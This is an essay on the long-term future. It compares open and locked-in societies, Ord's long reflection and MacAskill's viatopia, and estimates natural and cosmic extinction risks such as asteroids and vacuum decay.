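A civilization unsure whether it is safer to become static or stay open would have to compare two risks. Suppose it is 99% confident that no unforeseen dangers remain. If it becomes static, it accepts a 1% chance of eventual ruin. If it stays open, and openness carries a 0.01% risk of catastrophe per century, its total risk reaches 1% after about 100 centuries. It could perhaps do better by keeping a small, careful research effort alive, if its researchers remained free to say that the official view was wrong.

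### When nobody survives the error

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that we can't deal with existential risks the way we usually correct errors, after making them, because nobody may be left to learn from the mistake. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he adds that we have "no track record of surviving" man-made dangers, so humanity's long survival is little reason for confidence.

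Trial and error also gives people a motive to change. Ord told Fitch that political failures help build the will for reform, because everyone can see how bad things have become. With existential risk, people will have to find that will without vivid examples from their parents' generation. Voters also can't punish a government for human extinction as they can for a flood it failed to prevent. An open society may therefore respond too late even when its scientists have understood the danger.

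Followers of Popper can reply that people don't have to try out every mistake. Popper said that scientists let their theories die in their place. Physicists could check on paper, for example, whether the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. But calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's lithium isotopes. If the earlier calculation about the atmosphere had contained a mistake of this kind, there might have been nobody left to correct it.

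People can also learn from accidents that are dangerous but not fatal to everyone. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a direct line between their governments the next year. Open societies should be better at this, because their officials find it harder to hide what went wrong. When anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the truth until the 1990s. Some disasters, however, may come without a smaller accident to learn from first.

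Another reply is to carry out risky experiments where failure can do little harm. A review of Deutsch's book in The New York Review of Books describes a scenario in which people live so far away in space that their failed experiments wouldn't endanger those who stayed at home. This might work for strange forms of government or unusual changes to the human body, but it would not work for an experiment that created something able to spread between the stars.

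Deutsch replies that a policy of caution can be fatal too. A pessimistic civilization, as he describes it, considers it immoral to do anything people haven't already tried many times, and it will be helpless when it meets a danger its precautions didn't cover. He also argues that the harm an innovation can do is always finite unless it ends the growth of knowledge, whereas the good it can do is unlimited. That exception is large because it includes extinction and permanent tyranny, the cases that worry Bostrom.

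A sympathizer could add that faster research shortens periods of danger. Suppose people invent an easily made weapon and, 30 years later, a reliable defence. If the risk of catastrophe in between is 0.5% a year, they have an 86% chance of getting through. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would shrink to 15 years and the chance would rise to 93%. But speed helps only if a defence is possible and the danger builds up over time. If inventions are like balls drawn blindly from Bostrom's urn, and one of them would destroy civilization at once, drawing faster only brings the disaster forward.

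Deutsch and Bostrom agree that people need foresight, and that foresight comes from knowledge. They differ mostly about what to do when someone proposes an experiment that might be fatal and critics can't settle whether it would be. Error correction doesn't require people to go ahead. An open society could postpone the experiment and keep arguing, as long as people could criticize and reverse the postponement.

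### What an open society would have to fix for ever

An open society can vote to end its own openness. If each election carried a 1% chance of bringing in a government that permanently abolished elections, and elections were held every five years, this would be more likely than not to happen within 350 years. Popper wrote that complete openness would defeat itself. His solution was that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government. He rejected even the usual safeguard of requiring a two-thirds or three-quarters vote, because a constitution that sets such a threshold allows for the end of democracy.

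In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill generalizes this into what he calls the lock-in paradox. People have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a single set of values from becoming permanent. In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, he argues that complete laissez-faire would let the ideologies that produce the most military power suppress the others.

MacAskill wants this limited lock-in to support a "morally exploratory world", arranged so that better moral views and institutions tend to win out over time through argument, reflection and empathy. A society's fast population growth or economic success doesn't show that it is morally better. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people shouldn't lock in today's Western values, because if the Nazis had won the war, their descendants would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress.

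A morally exploratory world would protect some forms of free speech, because better ideas can't spread without them. It might also have international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Within these limits, people could try out different political systems and ways of life. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) notes that MacAskill cites John Stuart Mill in support of such experiments, and that he is rather critical of world government because he fears moral uniformity.

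Deutsch suggests a more general rule in an imaginary dialogue in his book, where Socrates wonders whether the imperative not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes is the only moral imperative. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests locking in a commitment to minimize lock-in.

| | Fixed | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | A majority can dismiss the government, and no majority can abolish this rule | Who governs, and with what policies |
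| Deutsch | Nobody may destroy the means of correcting mistakes | Every theory, custom and institution that people remain able to criticize |
| MacAskill | Some forms of free speech, and limits on any one country's dominance | Moral views, political systems and ways of life |
| Ord | Lock-in has to be as small as possible | Everything that people can leave open without risking a larger lock-in |

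Ord's rule is the most flexible, because it allows people to make a small thing permanent to prevent something worse. Extinction is the most complete lock-in, so a permanent ban on weapons that could kill everyone would probably satisfy the rule. A permanent ban on most of biology might not, since it would close off many possible futures. But people would have to judge which of two measures locks in more, and they have no way to measure this. The rule would also stop people from making a wonderful society permanent, even if they had good reason to think it was the best they could have.

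Space settlement shows how hard these judgements could be. The review of Deutsch suggests that distant settlements would give people room to experiment. But Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports MacAskill's worry that settling space soon could lock in values, because the first settlers' laws and distribution of power might determine who can use other worlds. An open society might therefore have to forbid some members from leaving to try something new.

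Critics point out that openness isn't neutral between moral views. *Questions about value lock-in, paternalism, and empowerment* argues that anyone who wants to preserve meaningful free choice must already have some view of which choices are meaningful. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as saying that if lock-in will happen anyway, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", and objects that he pays too little attention to conscience. A religious community that believes its doctrine is final, for example, might regard a permanently exploratory world as a defeat, because the community could keep its faith but couldn't impose it on everyone or prevent its own children from hearing the alternatives.

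Somebody also has to enforce the fixed rules. Crooked Timber complains that MacAskill says little about the practices and institutions that prevent empires and keep different cultures alive. Hanson objects that a central power given this job might make its own values permanent. If several countries shared the job, they would have to keep agreeing on what the rules meant. A machine-run institution could in principle guard elections for millions of years, and Finnveden and colleagues note that liberal democracy may need this kind of stability to survive in the long run. But the founders might get the rules wrong. For instance, a permanent law of one person, one vote could become unworkable if people learned to copy their minds, because anyone could win an election by making enough copies.

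Temporary rules would avoid this problem. MacAskill later included "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. Suppose a treaty against conquest lapses every 20 years unless its members renew it, and they have a 95% chance of renewing it each time. They can correct its mistakes at every renewal, but the treaty will last only 400 years on average. A permanent treaty would not lapse, but it would also preserve any mistakes its members missed when they signed it.

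## The long reflection and viatopia as transitional secure societies

Ord and MacAskill want humanity to reach a safe condition and then use it to work out where to go next. They see this safe society as a temporary stage because they expect civilization to know better later. Ord's version is the long reflection, the second of his three phases, and MacAskill has since proposed a more general one called viatopia.

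### What the long reflection would decide

The long reflection would begin once existential risk was low and likely to stay low. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post that quotes the main passages of *The Precipice*, gives Ord's account of how people would then choose a future. If moral questions have true answers, people should look for them, and if not, for the answer they would all reach through an ideal process of reflection. If reason can't settle some disputes, they should find the future that best reconciles the remaining views, perhaps by dividing the galaxies among them.

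MacAskill considered a similar division in a 2018 interview, which Michael Aird (2020) excerpts in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Ten billion people might each receive about a thousand galaxies and then trade. He expected a pretty good outcome but perhaps not the best one, because if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might not find it.

Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue during the long reflection, as they did during the Renaissance. In passages that Aird quotes, Ord says people need only be confident enough about the broad shape of their aim before each bold step that could lock in much of the future, such as settling other galaxies.

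Ord suggests making the commitment to safety very hard but not impossible to overturn, in case people one day have good reason to choose extinction. As with constitutions, overturning it could be made difficult, perhaps by requiring a long delay or a large supermajority. Popper, by contrast, rejected supermajority rules for abolishing democracy.

Ord guesses that the reflection should take centuries or more. In 2018, MacAskill described ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview he mentioned perhaps a million years. Even 10,000 years would be a short time to spend deciding what to do with a billion-year future, equivalent to about seven hours of an 80-year life.

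The longer the reflection lasts, the safer the society has to be. If the total risk during the reflection is to stay at 1%, the risk per century can be about 0.2% for a reflection of 500 years, but only 0.01% for one of 10,000 years and 0.0001% for one of a million years. A civilization could therefore be safe enough for a short reflection long before it was safe enough for the rest of its future.

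### Whether safety can come first

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), doubts that the phases can happen in this order. He argues that eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to create one is the sort of question the reflection is supposed to consider. MacAskill also imagined that people might enhance their own intelligence before reflecting, but whether humans should redesign themselves is another question for the reflection.

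Ord answers the political half of this objection by suggesting that humanity may need only the minimum of binding international rules required to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. This helps, because a treaty is easier to undo than a world state or a redesigned species. But Stocker is probably right that a civilization would have to make some of its largest decisions before it had reflected on them.

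Stocker also expects people to break the agreement to wait. The first group to explore the galaxy might gain enough to make leaving early worthwhile for them, even if it was bad for everyone else. If a thousand groups could leave, and each had a 0.01% chance per century of doing so, the chance that all of them would wait 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from leaving early. Aird admits that nobody has a detailed answer to this problem, but he thinks a civilization that had already made itself safe would probably have found some good answers.

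A shorter reflection would be much easier to protect. If it took ten years, the chance that any of those thousand groups left early would be about 1%. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of the idea, calls a thousand-year freeze on progress untenable but suggests that AI might eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they could in a thousand without it. It argues that the stakes justify some delay, since if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them.

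One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objects that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people keep checking them against the world. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of a hundred steps has a 37% chance of containing no mistake. In 2018, MacAskill thought machines should supply arguments and leave the judgements to people, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to tell a machine to find out what is right and then do it. If people have to follow the arguments themselves, the speed of human thought limits how quickly the reflection can finish.

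### Whether it would ever end

Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could limit the restrictions to a few bold steps. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), he points out that many small local choices are correlated, and that within a few decades they often add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. Nobody decided that whole cities should depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding those cities for pedestrians would now take generations. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks this coordination should be called "world government".

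This is a strong objection to freezing society, but Aird says the long reflection would block only actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes. People could still do minor things and things they were already confident about. Hanson's point about small choices still matters, because those choices could settle large questions before anyone had thought about them. Defenders of the long reflection must accept either some of this drift or the world government. Accepting the drift seems better, since a ban on a short list of actions, such as launching ships to other stars, would be much easier to enforce and to lift.

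Hanson also fears that the reflection would become permanent. People would get used to a static world of moral discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt. Suppose the reflection has a 10% chance of ending in the first century, and in each later century the chance is 90% of what it was the century before, because people become more attached to it. The reflection then has a 36% chance of never ending, by the arithmetic of Ord's risk budget. If technology was still far below its limits, this would be permanent stagnation in Bostrom's classification, and so an existential catastrophe.

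The reflection could instead lapse unless people voted to renew it. That would remove the veto on ending it, but if renewal also required a strong consensus, a small group could end it too early.

### Whether a pause would improve judgement

Even a reflection that ended on time might not make people wiser. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that practical consequences discourage mistaken beliefs. Firms lose money and armies lose wars when they misunderstand the world. Without such pressures, ideas could spread because they are fun to believe or because believers shame doubters. If the economy also stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to fight over resources.

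Larks cites Japan's centuries of isolation as an example, which he says produced no great advance as far as he knows. But in 1804, during that isolation, the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a tumour under general anaesthesia, about four decades before Western surgeons began to use ether. War and commerce also reward propaganda and advertising. Larks admits that the long reflection may not forbid economic growth, and his worry is much weaker if it doesn't. He would prefer people to reflect while they grow richer and settle space, but if they settled space first, they might have nothing important left to decide.

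MacAskill suggested in *What We Owe the Future* that migration could show which societies are better. Larks replies by imagining two societies, one that raises many children and another that raises none and is slightly happier. The children move to the happier society when they grow up, so migration makes that society look better, although it couldn't exist without the other. MacAskill's proposed limits on any country's population might also stop people from moving to the places they liked most.

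Commenting on Larks's essay, Lukas Gloor adds that people's conclusions may depend on the order in which they hear the arguments. He also notes that many altruists form their values out of desperation at the state of the world. People in a society that had already dealt with its urgent problems might come to care about different things, which he considers neither good nor bad in itself.

More time for reflection may not help if the people reflecting reason badly. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realize how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would take a long process that might fail. *Reading List Preview* asks how anyone could know that the reflection was complete, and points out that most people took no part in the Renaissance, so a small circle of thinkers might decide for all of humanity.

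### MacAskill's viatopia

In the essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 7 January 2026), MacAskill makes a newer proposal for what kind of society people should aim for once AI far surpasses human ability. He suggests an intermediate state that is "on track for a near-best future", whatever that future turns out to be. He calls this state a viatopia, meaning "by way of this place". He compares humanity to lost travellers who don't know their destination but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, but there could be others, and the proposal does not depend on a long pause. MacAskill thinks AI might make reflection so fast that a viatopia need not last long.

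MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. He argues that every generation has been confident about its utopias, and that later generations have found them appalling. He also contrasts it with Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which tackles the most urgent problems one at a time. He likes much about piecemeal engineering, but thinks people will face too many huge problems at once to manage without some idea of where society should be going. For instance, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser first.

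In the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill presents improving the futures in which humanity survives as a complement to preventing extinction. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he concludes the introductory essay by recommending viatopia over any narrow picture of the best future.

Forethought's essay gives a provisional list of features. Some are things that would be useful whatever people decided to aim for:

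- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

The others help a society to steer. People should keep many futures possible, be able and willing to reflect on their values, and debate in ways that let better arguments win over time. Their decision-making should help them get what they value, and these arrangements should be hard to overturn. *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk* similarly argues that people would have to lock in the process of reflection, or somebody would eventually reverse it. This is MacAskill's lock-in paradox again, and it leaves viatopia open to Hanson's worry about permanence.

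A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. This definition does not require a viatopia to be safe or transitional. If extinction has a value of zero, a society with an even chance of either extinction or the best feasible future would just qualify. A society that was certain to stay forever at 60% of the best feasible value would also qualify, although it would not be a transition to anything else.

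For moral views that reject such numerical comparisons, MacAskill suggests instead that the society must have a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This standard would rule out the gamble with extinction.

### A safe society with no agreed goal

A society could have an extinction risk of 0.01% a century and widely shared power, yet no common goal. Some of its members might want to fill the galaxy with happy people, others might want to leave it as wilderness, and most might have no opinion.

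The long reflection can start from this disagreement, but the society would also have to be safe from unrecoverable collapse and dystopia. Because power is widely shared, many groups might be able to launch starships, so they would need an agreement to wait that they could enforce on one another. They would also have to try seriously to settle their disagreement, or at least find a fair compromise, and have some way of deciding when they had reflected enough.

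A viatopia might not require any of these groups to wait, or ever to agree. Whether a society qualified would depend on where it was heading. A society that was already settling space could qualify if the groups were likely to trade until each had most of what it valued. It would not qualify if they were likely to race for territory and waste nearly everything they won, even if it was safe and equal at present.

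People in such a society would find it hard to tell whether they were on track or stuck, and the longer a successful reflection would take, the harder it would be. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the society is stuck and will never finish reflecting, or that it is on track and has a 10% chance of finishing in each century. After 20 centuries without a result, she should be 89% confident that it is stuck. But if a society on track would have only a 1% chance of finishing per century, the same 20 centuries should raise her confidence only to 55%.

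She would learn more from how people in the society argue. It is a good sign if they sometimes change their minds, if critics can win power and alter the rules, and if old disputes gradually narrow. It is a bad sign if everyone praises debate but no argument ever changes a policy. She would learn little from how content people are. *Viatopia and Buy-In* predicts that viatopia will win wide support because most people are satisfied once they have enough, but satisfied people may also see no reason to move on.

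### Security as a condition for choosing

A society that is very unlikely to die out may still make a terrible choice. Suppose people reflect for 100 centuries with an extinction risk of 0.01% per century, and then have a 20% chance of choosing a dismally and irreversibly flawed future. They have a 99% chance of surviving the reflection, but the total existential risk is about 21%, nearly all of it from the choice, so the society isn't secure by Ord's definition.

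Yet Ord places security before the long reflection, when nobody knows which choice is right. This makes sense if security at that stage means that accidents, attacks and hasty decisions are unlikely to prevent people from choosing. People who still had a 20% chance of choosing disastrously could then keep thinking. In the example, another 100 centuries of reflection would add about one percentage point of risk. The extra reflection would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a disastrous choice from 20% to below about 19.2%.

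The safety of a waystation also doesn't carry over to the destination. A civilization that kept its risk low by staying on a few planets under shared rules might lose that protection once its members spread across the galaxy. It would have to survive the reflection, choose well and then be safe in the future it chose.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposes a permanent viatopia, "all the way down", in which people always treat their answer to how they should live as provisional. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt's similar thought that reflection might continue into the deep future, with people taking up new questions as they arise. Such a society could avoid the danger of a single irreversible choice, but it would have to stay safe indefinitely rather than for a limited time.

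## Natural and cosmic hazards that limit any civilization

Any society humanity settles on will face the same natural hazards. Asteroids will keep crossing the Earth's orbit, the Sun will keep getting brighter, and usable energy will eventually run out. A capable civilization could survive many of these hazards by preparing for them or by living in many places. There is no known defence against a few others, and running out of usable energy probably limits how long any civilization can last.

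### Hazards that preparation could defeat

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects estimates of how often the best-known natural disasters happen.

| Hazard | Average interval | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 1 km or more | 500,000 years | Detection and deflection |
| Asteroid of 5 km or more | 6 million years | Detection and deflection |
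| Eruption of over 1,000 km³ | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | Stored food, or food grown without sunlight |
| Flood basalt (a vast outpouring of lava) | 32 million years | Self-contained settlements, on or off the Earth |
| Dangerous nearby supernova | 100 million years | Shelters, settlements around other stars |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | Shelters, settlements around other stars |

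Most of these events would probably leave survivors. According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everybody, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The largest eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. If eruptions of over 1,000 km³ happen every 17,000 years, our species has lived through about a dozen of them.

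Of the defenses against natural hazards, protection against asteroids is the most advanced. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting, but people with enough food could survive the years of reduced sunlight that followed.

Unlike the other hazards, the brightening of the Sun is certain, but a civilization would have about a billion years to prepare. People could shade the Earth, slowly widen its orbit, or leave. Moving to another star would also let them avoid the Sun's death, and the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

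### What humanity's survival so far can prove

A list of known hazards may omit undiscovered ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by relying only on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction, μ, is constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). If μ were one in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting this long, so they consider a natural rate that high almost impossible. If μ were one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, which makes that rate merely unlikely.

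Applying the same one in ten standard to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives the bound of one in 870,000 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. None of these bounds covers nuclear weapons or other dangers that our ancestors did not face.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which might bias it. If science took a long time to develop, any species that developed it would have a long history, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test for this bias by modelling the development of science as a chance event. If extinction rates were very high, most of the few species that developed science would have done so unusually quickly and would have short histories. Humanity's long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate. In their simplest model, the bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two.

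The exception is a model in which science always takes the same time to arrive, say 200,000 years. In that case, we could learn nothing about the extinction rate from having survived that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, a species would have only about a one in 485 million chance of surviving for 200,000 years (they give one in 200 million, but the formula gives 485 million). They think it overconfident to claim that an early start to science is even less likely than that. They also note that some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before most of humanity.

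### What the date of the Earth's formation can prove

Some catastrophes would leave no survivors anywhere nearby. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, consider events that would permanently sterilize a planet. They point out that even if such events happened every 10,000 years in a typical part of the universe, we would still find ourselves in a part that had escaped them.

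Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's formation date to estimate how often catastrophes could wipe out whole regions of space. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late for a habitable planet. If such catastrophes were frequent, few regions would last long enough to produce a planet so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen in any one place less than once every 1.1 billion years on average.

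In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent found an error in the first version of their argument. An asteroid can sterilize a planet only after the planet exists, so a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whether it formed early or late. We therefore can't infer the risk from asteroids from when the Earth formed. The argument works only for something that would destroy a region of space even before it contained any planets.

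The main candidate is vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's formation date mainly to assess this risk. For catastrophes that would turn planets into black holes or exotic matter, they point instead to the other planets of the solar system and many very old stars, which are still intact.

### From yearly bounds to a long future

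Over a long future, these yearly bounds leave a great deal of room for disaster.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Chance of surviving a million years | Chance of surviving a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | *Homo sapiens*, near-certain bound | practically nil | practically nil |
| 1 in 87,000 | *Homo sapiens*, weaker standard of proof | 0.001% | practically nil |
| 1 in 870,000 | Genus *Homo*, weaker standard of proof | 32% | practically nil |
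| 1 in 30 million | Mass extinctions, if each one killed everybody | 97% | practically nil |
| 1 in 1.1 billion | Tegmark and Bostrom's bound | 99.9% | 40% |

The rates based on human survival and on the Earth's age are upper limits, so they don't imply that nature will probably destroy humanity within a million years. The true rates may be thousands of times lower, but we can't tell from these limits whether they are.

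This follows from the method, because an extinction rate that gave humanity a one in ten chance of lasting until now also gives it a one in ten chance of lasting as long again. At this standard of proof, a civilization can never show from its age alone that it has more than a 10% chance of doubling that age. A civilization whose true rate was one in 100 billion a year would have a 99% chance of surviving the next billion years, but to show this from its own survival it would need a record of about 230 billion years, roughly 17 times the age of the universe.

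A civilization that wants more assurance has to study each hazard separately, for example by counting craters and tracking asteroids. It can then also reduce how often these hazards occur, which matters more over a billion years than measuring their frequency.

### Vacuum decay

The Higgs field, which gives many elementary particles their mass, has the same average value throughout empty space. Under the Standard Model, the accepted theory of these particles, the field might have another state with lower energy, on the far side of an energy barrier. If so, our vacuum is *metastable*, meaning it can last a very long time but not forever.

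Quantum mechanics allows the field to tunnel through the barrier in some tiny region. That region would grow into a bubble expanding at almost the speed of light, and nothing like our matter could exist inside it. People would have almost no warning, because light from the bubble would arrive only just before the bubble did. As with any disaster that spreads at the speed of light, only settlements permanently out of its reach would be safe.

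Physicists write the rate at which bubbles form, per unit of volume and time, as

γ = *A* × e^(−*S*), with *S* = 8π²/(3|λ|).

Here λ measures how strongly the Higgs field interacts with itself at extremely high energies, and it must be negative for this kind of decay to occur. *A* collects the effects of small fluctuations in the fields. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, calculate that λ falls to −0.0138, which makes *S* about 1,900 and e^(−*S*) about 10⁻⁸²⁶. Because λ is in the exponent, making it a tenth more negative would multiply e^(−*S*) by about 10⁷⁵.

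Andreassen and colleagues first estimated the vacuum's lifetime at 10¹⁶¹ years, and were 95% confident that it exceeds 10⁶⁵ years. The 2018 journal version lowered these figures to 10¹³⁹ and 10⁵⁸ years, according to Harvard Physics' *The Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*.

Later estimates changed by even larger factors. Chigusa, Moroi and Shoji (2018), in *Decay Rate of Electroweak Vacuum in the Standard Model and Beyond*, calculated a rate of 10⁻⁵⁸² bubbles per billion years in a cubic gigaparsec, a cube of space about 3.3 billion light years wide. Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, put it at 10⁻⁸⁷¹, largely because they used newer measurements of quantities such as the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. They also found that earlier physicists had counted certain fluctuations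 too many times. Correcting this raised the calculated rate by a factor of about a million, which is small compared with the difference between the two estimates.

These rates are hard to compare with Andreassen and colleagues' lifetime, which is the fourth root of 1/γ. By that measure, Baratella and colleagues' rate gives a lifetime of about 10²²⁷ years. Jožef Stefan Institute's *The Standard Model lifetime is slightly shorter* gives 10⁷⁹⁰ years instead of 10⁷⁹⁴ for the corrected calculation. But on all of these estimates, the chance of decay in the next billion years has hundreds of zeros after the decimal point.

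The vacuum may even be completely stable. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) explains that the answer depends on how physicists determine the top quark's mass. Stability requires a mass below about 171.5 GeV (a unit of particle mass). Two leading values are within about one standard deviation of this limit, and another is 2.6 standard deviations above it. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) likewise finds that present measurements can't rule out stability.

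All these calculations apply the Standard Model at energies where nobody has tested it. The Higgs field's energy turns negative only at field strengths of about 10¹⁰ GeV, nearly a million times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Andreassen and colleagues warn that unknown physics at still higher energies could let the vacuum decay in new ways, and they conclude that allowing for this leaves no sensible lower bound on its lifetime.

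### Whether anyone could trigger it

A metastable vacuum would be much more dangerous if advanced technology could make it decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 experts about this and received 20 replies. The average probability that the vacuum is metastable was 45.6%, but seven physicists answered 10% or less, mostly because they expect the Standard Model to fail at the high energies involved. Another seven, who gave more weight to the model's prediction of metastability, answered 70% or more. The other six chose 50%, often to indicate that nobody could know.

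The physicists disagreed just as strongly about whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay in a metastable vacuum. Eleven of them said there was no chance. Some argued that the very hot early universe, or some natural event since then, would already have done it. Five gave probabilities of 90% or more, because they thought a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything that physics allows. They suggested particle accelerators as wide as the Sun, or artificial black holes. (Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8%, which seems to be a mistake, since those five answers alone would bring the average of 20 to at least 22.5%.)

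JordanStone argues that some disasters would become more likely as independent settlements multiplied. If the five are right, vacuum decay is one of those disasters, but the risk of spontaneous decay doesn't depend on what people do.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Bostrom's warning about very low calculated risks, that most of the real risk may come from a mistake in the analysis, applies strongly to a figure like 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the point as a formula. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the argument being sound, then

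P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In their example, a report gives a calculated risk of one in a billion. The chance that the report is flawed is one in a thousand, and so is the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million. The same chance of a flaw would hardly change a calculated risk of 10%.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know that lives are at stake. An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out, as in the Castle Bravo test, or because the theory behind it is wrong. Lord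 Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody at the time knew that radioactivity heats it.

The safety case for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven shows how errors can persist in an important argument. Some people feared that the accelerator might trigger vacuum decay or turn the Earth into exotic matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and that the Earth and Moon are still here. The accelerator had been running for about five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that we would observe our own survival however dangerous such collisions were. Kent then found an error in their correction. He also objected to their figure of 10⁻¹² a year for the risk from accelerators, which depended on the assumption that natural collisions would cause a disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. On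 the most cautious assumptions, this factor was only ten. These errors don't show that accelerators are dangerous, but they make it hard to believe that such arguments fail only once in a trillion times.

For vacuum decay, the chance that the calculations are flawed is much higher than one in a thousand, because many physicists expect the Standard Model to break down at the relevant energies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the calculations don't apply, and that the true risk is then 1% per billion years, which is well within Tegmark and Bostrom's bound. The total risk would be 0.1% over the next billion years and about 10% over a trillion. If a civilization wanted to keep its total risk below 1% for a trillion years, vacuum decay alone would put it over that limit. Better physics might lower the estimate, but nobody knows of anything the civilization could build to protect itself.

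Independent arguments can reduce the chance of error, though never to zero. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make dangerous black holes. The study argued that such black holes would evaporate, that if any didn't, they could not lose their electric charge, and that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The second and third arguments each give some protection if the one before fails. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound doesn't depend on the Standard Model, so it supports the vacuum calculations in a similar way, though much more weakly.

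Ord and colleagues accept that their argument may be flawed. But even if it has only a 10% chance of being right, the risk in their example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times what the report calculated.

### Extraterrestrials and simulators

Tegmark and Bostrom also list "a hostile space-colonizing robot race" among the possible catastrophes, but neither of their arguments applies well to this danger. Robots would not have to turn planets into black holes, and as Kent remarks, they would be more likely to colonize existing planets than to wait for new ones to form. Our failure to see them is also weak evidence against them if they spread at nearly the speed of light, because we would see them only shortly before they arrived.

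In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom thought that we were very unlikely to meet aliens soon, but that a civilization spread across many galaxies might eventually meet some. Such a civilization could do more to prepare for aliens than for vacuum decay. If it were technologically mature, it would have little to fear from better technology, though the aliens might control more resources. MacAskill suggests that defenders could see an invasion coming years ahead, which would also help, unless the invaders travelled almost as fast as the light that revealed them.

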